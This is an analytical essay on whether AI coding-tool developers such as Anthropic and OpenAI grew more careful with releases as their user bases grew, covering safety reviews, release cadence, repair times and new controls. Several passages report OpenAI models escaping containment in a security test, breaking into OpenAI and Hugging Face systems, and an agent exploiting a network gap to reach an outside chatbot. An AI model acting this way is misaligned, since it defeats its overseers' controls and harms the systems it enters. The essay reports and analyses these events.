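OpenAI regards letting staff use a new model as a large increase in risk, because the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and replays records of internal Codex work to see how the model behaves. Before release, the company runs more tests, reviews the warnings that monitors raised during staff use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers.

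This process is much more formal than the one OpenAI had for GPT-4o, and it has delayed some releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was among the models OpenAI delayed because they were not yet ready to pass its safety standards. The delays and extra monitoring also cost money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the additional computing at 20% during development.

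An obvious weakness of the reviews is that the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has passed. To judge how strict the reviews are, outsiders would need to know how many models failed and what evidence would have changed the decision. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a more demanding standard, the "safety case", which is a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. The paper calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

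### Keeping a model inside the company

Limiting a model to staff reduces the number of people who can misuse it or be harmed by its faults, but a model can do serious harm before it has any customers. During an internal security test in July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release.

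A second, smaller failure followed on 20 September. An agent on a training task found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI's new control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

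The number of human users is a poor measure of risk at this stage. One OpenAI research project used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A job like that can take a huge number of actions without anyone checking each one. Staff use can also affect customers, because agents write most of the code in Claude Code and Codex. An unreleased model with access to that code could introduce a security hole that reaches millions of people in the next update.

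Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their companies' strongest models are fit for release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) bases this on more than two dozen sources, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

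An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed the first phase of training for a recent model.

The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small share of the staff at companies with thousands of employees. Still, their concern about internal use is consistent with what happened at OpenAI in July, and Anthropic accepted the main point in its reply. The report is also relevant to OpenAI's 2025 promise to let testers' judgment block a launch. Mills's sources presumably know more about these models than any eval can show. The models they worry about remain unreleased so far, though it is less clear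 whether their doubts are the reason.

### Does capability or audience size drive the caution?

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the best test, because they are the same model and Anthropic released both on the same day. It released Fable 5, which has the dangerous abilities blocked, to the general public, and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few hundred organisations at most. If Anthropic had mainly feared that a fault would reach too many people, it would have limited Fable 5 as well. Several of the organisations it gave Mythos 5 to are among the largest companies in the world, so it cared more about who had access than about how many people did.

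OpenAI's strictest isolation likewise applies to research models with no customers. In its policy proposals, the company asks the US Congress for "capability-based" safety rules. But its legal obligations still depend partly on whether a model has been released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its compliance with Californian and European law, applies to externally deployed models and only in some cases to internal use.

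Audience size does have some influence. OpenAI adds tests before a public release partly because the number and variety of users and tasks rise so sharply. But caution about capability doesn't have to increase with the number of users, and can even decrease. To see why, add a term M(t) to the earlier cost model for the expected harm from a major attack:

c(t) + M(t) + N[h(t) + d·t]

If one attacker with access is enough to cause the harm, M(t) is about the same for any number of users. Suppose it starts at $100 million and each day of work on safeguards removes 5% of what remains. Delay again costs each user five cents a day. If we ignore ordinary faults and the cost of the work, a company with one million users should wait about 90 days and a company with ten million should wait about 45. The larger company should release sooner because each day of delay costs its users ten times as much.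 A larger audience probably also contains more attackers, which would narrow the gap between the two waits.

Both companies in this example would do better to separate the dangerous ability from the rest of the model. They could then give most users the improvement quickly and spend longer on the part that could cause an attack. Anthropic did roughly this with Fable 5, and OpenAI did it with Astra.

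None of this makes a new model's everyday work more reliable. On 16 April 2026, nine days after withholding Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with the length limit that made its coding worse. The company missed that problem even while it was being very careful about security. Models also don't always take longer to release than features. Auto mode took about seven months to go from a staff trial to the default on most plans, while Fable 5 came nine weeks after Mythos Preview. Developers seem to slow down when they recognise a change as a security risk, whether it is a model or a feature.

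## Have developers become more careful as their paying user bases grew?

Developers slowed down in 2026 when they recognised a security risk, but that doesn't show whether they became more careful with ordinary changes as they gained customers. Codex grew from about one million weekly users in February to five million in early June, and Claude Code's annualised revenue rose more than fivefold over about the same months.

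### What more care would look like

Outsiders can't watch a company test its software, so they have to judge its care from public signs, all of which can mislead.

| Sign | What would suggest more care | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Release frequency | Fewer versions | Each version may contain more changes |
| Staged rollouts | More changes go to a small group first | Companies rarely announce them |
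| Soak periods | Changes wait a fixed time before going further | Waiting finds little unless someone measures the right things |
| Stable channel | Customers can stay on older versions | It doesn't cover changes on the company's servers |
| Time to repair | Faults last for less time | Obvious faults are quicker to fix than hidden ones |
| Release notes | Every change in behaviour appears in them | Longer notes may only mean more changes |
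| Compensation | The company pays for its mistakes | The same gift can serve as advertising |

Release frequency is probably the weakest of these signs. In the earlier cost model, growing from one million to ten million users justified only 14 more hours of testing, so a careful company could grow that much and still release almost as often. Staged rollouts are better evidence, because a company with millions of users gives up very little by releasing to a tiny share of them first.

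### How often they release

Claude Code's version number rose by 82 in 72 days, from 2.1.116 on 20 April 2026 to 2.1.198 on 1 July, but Anthropic skips some numbers. Between 11 June and 10 September, Tech Dev Notes recorded 76 different versions while the number rose by 96. If Anthropic skipped numbers at a similar rate in spring, it made roughly 60 releases in those 72 days.

The number of Claude Code releases per month changed little. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an unofficial Japanese-language list, shows 22 releases in the four weeks to 29 April. Tech Dev Notes shows 22 in July and 27 in August. It shows none between 25 July and 2 August, but the next version followed in sequence, so probably no releases are missing from that gap. The pace may have eased in the autumn. According to Releasebot, Claude Code had reached 2.1.335 by 3 December, so the version number rose about a quarter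 more slowly than in summer.

Codex releases are harder to count because OpenAI publishes many test versions. At the end of April, changelogs.info's *Codex CLI* (2026) was tracking 30 versions, only three of them stable. The table therefore uses the version numbers of the terminal program's stable releases, though these can also skip numbers. OpenAI's *Codex changelog* (2026) lists version 0.87 in January, and the stable releases reached 0.125 in late April and 0.170 on 18 November.

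| Period in 2026 | Claude Code releases a week | Codex version numbers a week | Weekly Codex users |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April | 5.5 (four weeks to 29 April) | 2.5 to 3 | About one million, rising to four million |
| May to July | 5.4 (from 11 June) | 1.6 | Five million in early June; ten million in late July, including ChatGPT Work |
| August to early December | 6.1 in August, then about 4.4 (estimate) | 1.5 (to 18 November) | Over 40 million by mid-October, including ChatGPT Work |

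OpenAI has probably not slowed its releases of Codex as a whole, although releases of the terminal program seem to have become less frequent as its audience grew. In January, the terminal program made up most of the Codex software that OpenAI offered for users' computers, but in February OpenAI added a desktop app with its own releases. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine releases of the terminal program, including small fixes, and six of the app in the 23 days to 18 November, or more than four a week in total.

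OpenAI lets volunteers try versions of Codex CLI before they become stable. Version 0.146.0, released on 29 July, was the fourteenth test version with minor cleanup, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0* (2026). This is a useful precaution, but user growth since January can't explain it, because OpenAI's changelog already mentions test versions that month.

Release notes have become longer. Claude Code's notes averaged about 26 changes per version in April, while those for version 2.1.335 list more than 100. Some are tiny, such as showing three dots instead of a star while the agent works. Anthropic may be describing its changes more fully or putting more of them into each release. Larger releases would make faults harder to trace. OpenAI gave no details for two of the nine recent Codex versions, although anyone can compare the public code to see what changed.

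### How quickly they repair faults

Anthropic has fixed obvious failures quickly. On 16 June, about 10% of requests to its main models began to fail. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that engineers announced an investigation six minutes later and ended the failures in just under two hours. They resolved a similar problem with Opus 5 on 26 July in about an hour and a half.

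Faults in the installed program take longer to fix. Version 2.1.105 of Claude Code, released on 13 April, introduced at least three regressions. One stopped people from pasting a login code, and Anthropic fixed it the next day. Another disconnected some outside tools and lasted two days. A third, in which pressing Escape could close the connection to an outside tool, lasted 11 days. The stable channel runs about a week behind, so its users could have received version 2.1.105 after Anthropic had fixed the other two faults, unless the company held that version back.

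A trend in repair times is hard to find because the faults differ so much. Codex's missing library settings lasted 100 days when the product had about a million users, while Anthropic withdrew the question timer within two days in July. But users could see the timer at work and not the missing settings. A larger user base increases the chance that somebody will investigate a hidden fault, as Fitch did, even if the company's methods stay the same.

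### What came before each new control

If growth made developers more careful, they should have added some controls as their user bases grew, without waiting for something to go wrong. The table lists the main controls from earlier sections and the events that preceded them.

| New control | Date | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| More sensitive evals for Claude | September 2025 | Faults in Anthropic's serving machines |
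| OpenAI staff moved to the public Codex setup | October 2025 | Weeks of complaints about Codex |
| Soak periods and gradual rollouts for some Claude Code changes | April 2026 | Three faults in Claude Code |
| Approved version ranges for companies using Claude Code | June 2026 | No known failure |
| Claude Code's question timer made optional | July 2026 | Complaints about the 60-second default |
| Auto mode made the default after seven months of smaller steps | August 2026 | No known failure |
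| Safety reviews before staff use and before release at OpenAI | Announced November 2026 | A break-in during a security test and a gap in network controls |

Five of the seven controls followed a failure. Anthropic released auto mode slowly because it treated the mode as a security feature. Approved version ranges are therefore the control most likely to have resulted from growth in the paying user base. Large companies often want to test software before their staff use it, and Anthropic had more large companies as customers by June.

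This comparison is biased because a company has to explain itself after a public failure but has little reason to announce a control it adds quietly. Growth may also make a company more careful by exposing more failures. A fault that occurs in one session in 100,000 might produce a complaint every few weeks in a small product and dozens a day in a large one, so the larger company fixes its process sooner. Still, OpenAI celebrated its agents passing successive millions of users in July by resetting usage allowances, and did not announce any new testing.

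### Were the April promises kept?

Anthropic's promises after the decline in Claude Code are a good test because the company put them in writing more than seven months ago. It seems to have kept at least two. One was to improve its internal code-review tool and give it to customers. Anthropic now sells a Code Review product and has added another that can review pull requests, fix them and approve those a customer's rules allow, according to its *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026). In April it also promised guidance to stop instructions meant for one model from reaching others. By July each model had its own system prompt, which is a stronger safeguard than guidance.

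Anthropic's promise to run broad evals on every model for every change to the system prompt is harder to check, because outsiders have no results to examine. Tech Dev Notes mentions changes to Claude Code's built-in prompts, rules or instructions in 14 of the 17 versions released between 11 and 29 June. To keep its promise, Anthropic would have had to run those evals almost every working day, which automation makes possible.

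Anthropic's promise of soak periods and gradual rollouts extended an existing practice. A week before the postmortem, the company's release notes described a gradual rollout of a new tool for running commands on Windows. The promise covered only changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, so Anthropic did not break it by releasing the question timer to everyone.

Anthropic also said that a larger share of staff would use exactly the same version as the public. In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) described putting changes behind a feature flag and having employees use them first. The two practices are compatible if some employees do each, but Anthropic has not published how staff are divided between them. The mix matters because an experiment that ran only for staff helped hide the reasoning bug in spring.

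Wang and colleagues also provide the best figures on whether the process improved. From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The number of bad pull requests could still have risen. For example, if the team merged 1,000 in June and reversed 50, it might have merged 2,000 in September and reversed 60, a slight increase even though each one was less likely to be bad.

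Counting reversals misses faults that nobody noticed and bad changes that engineers sometimes repair without reversing. Agents may also have produced more small changes that were unlikely to cause trouble. Even so, a 40% fall is large, and the team also tracks incidents to make sure that reducing human review doesn't do damage. It now uses a classifier to decide whether a change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though some files always require at least one.

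More automated review doesn't necessarily mean better review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. It also describes a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code.

### The surge of July 2026

Rapid growth can also leave a company less time to be careful. In the 48 hours after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, traffic reached about twice its previous peak, according to 董. Within three days the Codex team had cut the context window, withdrawn an experimental reasoning setting, and corrected the model's overuse of agents at the highest reasoning level.

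The cut shrank the context window by 27%. A conversation of 300,000 tokens used to fit, but now Codex had to summarize it, and OpenAI had found in its 2025 evals that repeated summaries made results worse. The team had no time to test the change for long, but it had a good reason to hurry because the larger window was causing unexpected charges. Some users saw the cut as a hidden downgrade, while others praised Sottiaux for explaining it openly.

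OpenAI's decision to lift the five-hour usage limit during the same days is harder to defend on reliability grounds. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was warning of possible disruptions at the time. Lifting the limit was a sensible way to win customers while a new model had their attention, but it encouraged more use and added load to a system already under strain.

Within hours of OpenAI's announcement of seven million users, Anthropic extended a promotional price for Claude Fable 5 and raised Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%. 董 treats this as a reaction to OpenAI, which is likely, but the only evidence is the timing. In April, Anthropic had told Fortune (2026) that computing power was a constraint across the industry. If a third of Claude Code's load came from people who always used their full allowance, raising the limits would have increased total load by about 17%.

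### What mistakes cost a developer

Claude Code kept growing in the short term despite its decline in quality. Its annualised revenue rose by roughly two-thirds in April 2026, the month Anthropic admitted the faults, according to 虎嗅网's figures. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in number of business customers that month, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026).

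The penalty may come later, since companies take months to change suppliers. By late April, Anthropic's problems with quality, pricing, security and capacity had begun to reinforce each other, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). Anthropic's revenue then grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this slow by the company's standards and mainly blames the practical quality of its models compared with OpenAI's, along with Fable's data-retention rules. If that is right, customers punish a weak model more than a bad update, so a developer has more reason to hurry its next model than to delay its next release.

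People disagree about how easily customers can leave. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Claude Code is built so deeply into companies' testing and compliance systems that a better rival model won't dislodge it. Both views are plausible, because an individual can install Codex in minutes while a bank may need months of approvals.

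Easy switching could make developers either more careful or faster to release, because customers can leave over a fault or over a missing feature. The evidence from July suggests that developers worry more about lacking a feature. Adam Wolff expressed a similar view in his talk on Claude Code, saying that speed of learning is the only competitive advantage left once writing code costs almost nothing.

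Compensation has been small. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April. A reset at a random moment gives someone who uses their weekly allowance evenly an extra half a week of usage on average, worth about $12 on a $100-a-month plan. A programmer who lost a day's work to the faults lost far more. Customers who paid by the token had no allowance to reset, even though the reasoning bug could have raised their bills. OpenAI gave its users the same kind of reset in July to celebrate growth, so a reset is weak evidence of how seriously a company takes its mistakes.

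Contracts could create stronger incentives, but mainly for failures that are easy to measure. A customer and a supplier can agree on a refund if more than 1% of requests fail in any hour. That might have covered the June outage, but not the lost reasoning in spring, when the servers still returned answers but of lower quality. A contract could also require advance notice of changes. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, it said it would regularly update the model behind that API name, so developers could not count on the model staying the same.

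For now, customers mostly depend on what companies choose to disclose. An expert named Jethwa told LeadDev that customers should learn what changed, when, who was affected and how the company will prevent a repeat. LeadDev believes Anthropic's April postmortem met this standard. It mostly did, but Pro and Max subscribers could not learn from it that their lower default had lasted 15 days past the date it gave.

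Anthropic's plan to sell shares adds other pressures. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside the usual business risks. Its warnings about retired models and changing usage limits are more relevant to customers of coding products. Such warnings are weak evidence about engineering, because companies include them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

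In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI speed up its own development, and the company expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow the development of its most advanced models unless the whole industry does. However, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. That duty gives directors a reason to accept some delay, but it doesn't set any standard for testing software.

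### Comparing larger and smaller developers

If size made companies more careful, the largest should have the most careful practices, and some evidence supports this. Google kept each Gemini CLI version in preview for about a week, and Microsoft's GitHub kept its coding agent in preview for four months. Cursor, a much smaller company, replaced its Tab model every couple of hours during training.

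Amazon has more employees than Google, yet its release process still sent an attacker's code to customers. Company size is also a poor measure of user numbers. Gemini CLI comes from one of the world's largest companies, but it doesn't necessarily have more users than Claude Code.

Comparing companies with larger and smaller user bases can't isolate the effect of user numbers, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Google and Microsoft have sold software to businesses for decades and may have carried habits from that work into their AI products. A company with a weaker model has more reason to hurry, and one short of computing power may have to change its product to use less. Companies that publish detailed postmortems can also look less careful than companies that say nothing. There are only five or six developers and at least as many differences between them, so almost any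 explanation will fit.

Following one company over time removes some of these differences, but other things change along with its user base. Between early 2025 and late 2026, Anthropic gained users, its models became more capable, agents wrote a larger share of its code, and more reporters covered it. Even if its releases had clearly slowed, it would be unclear which of these changes was the cause.

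### The best case for each answer

The strongest evidence that growth brings care is how Anthropic treats its business customers. In April it restored high reasoning effort for Enterprise customers 15 days before it did so for individual subscribers. In August it made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans but let Enterprise customers choose whether to use it. On 28 August, at least a month after Opus 5 became available, it made the model the default for Enterprise customers who pay by the seat, "matching other premium plans", according to the release notes. As more of a developer's revenue comes from such customers, more of its users get changes later and have more control over them. Together with the fall in reversed changes, this is real progress.

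This caution is also selective. An individual subscriber may depend on the product as much as an Enterprise user does, but has less power to demand a delay. The pattern fits concern about important contracts better than concern about how many people a fault could reach.

The best argument that developers have not become more careful is that they have increased the number of changes they make much faster than the checks that outsiders can see. Wang and colleagues report that engineers and agents made about 2,500 changes a day to Anthropic's main shared codebase in May and more than 30,000 in September. Merged changes to Claude Code, which has a separate codebase, also more than doubled from June to September, and its team aims for most of them to need at most one person, who can be the author. If each change in the shared codebase became half as likely to contain a fault, a twelvefold rise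 in changes would still produce six times as many faults.

Growth alone seems to have had little effect on how carefully developers release ordinary changes. They became more careful mainly after public failures, and for customers who could insist on it. The drop in reversed changes at Anthropic is the best reason to think developers are becoming more careful, but it covers one product over four months and comes from the team that did the work.
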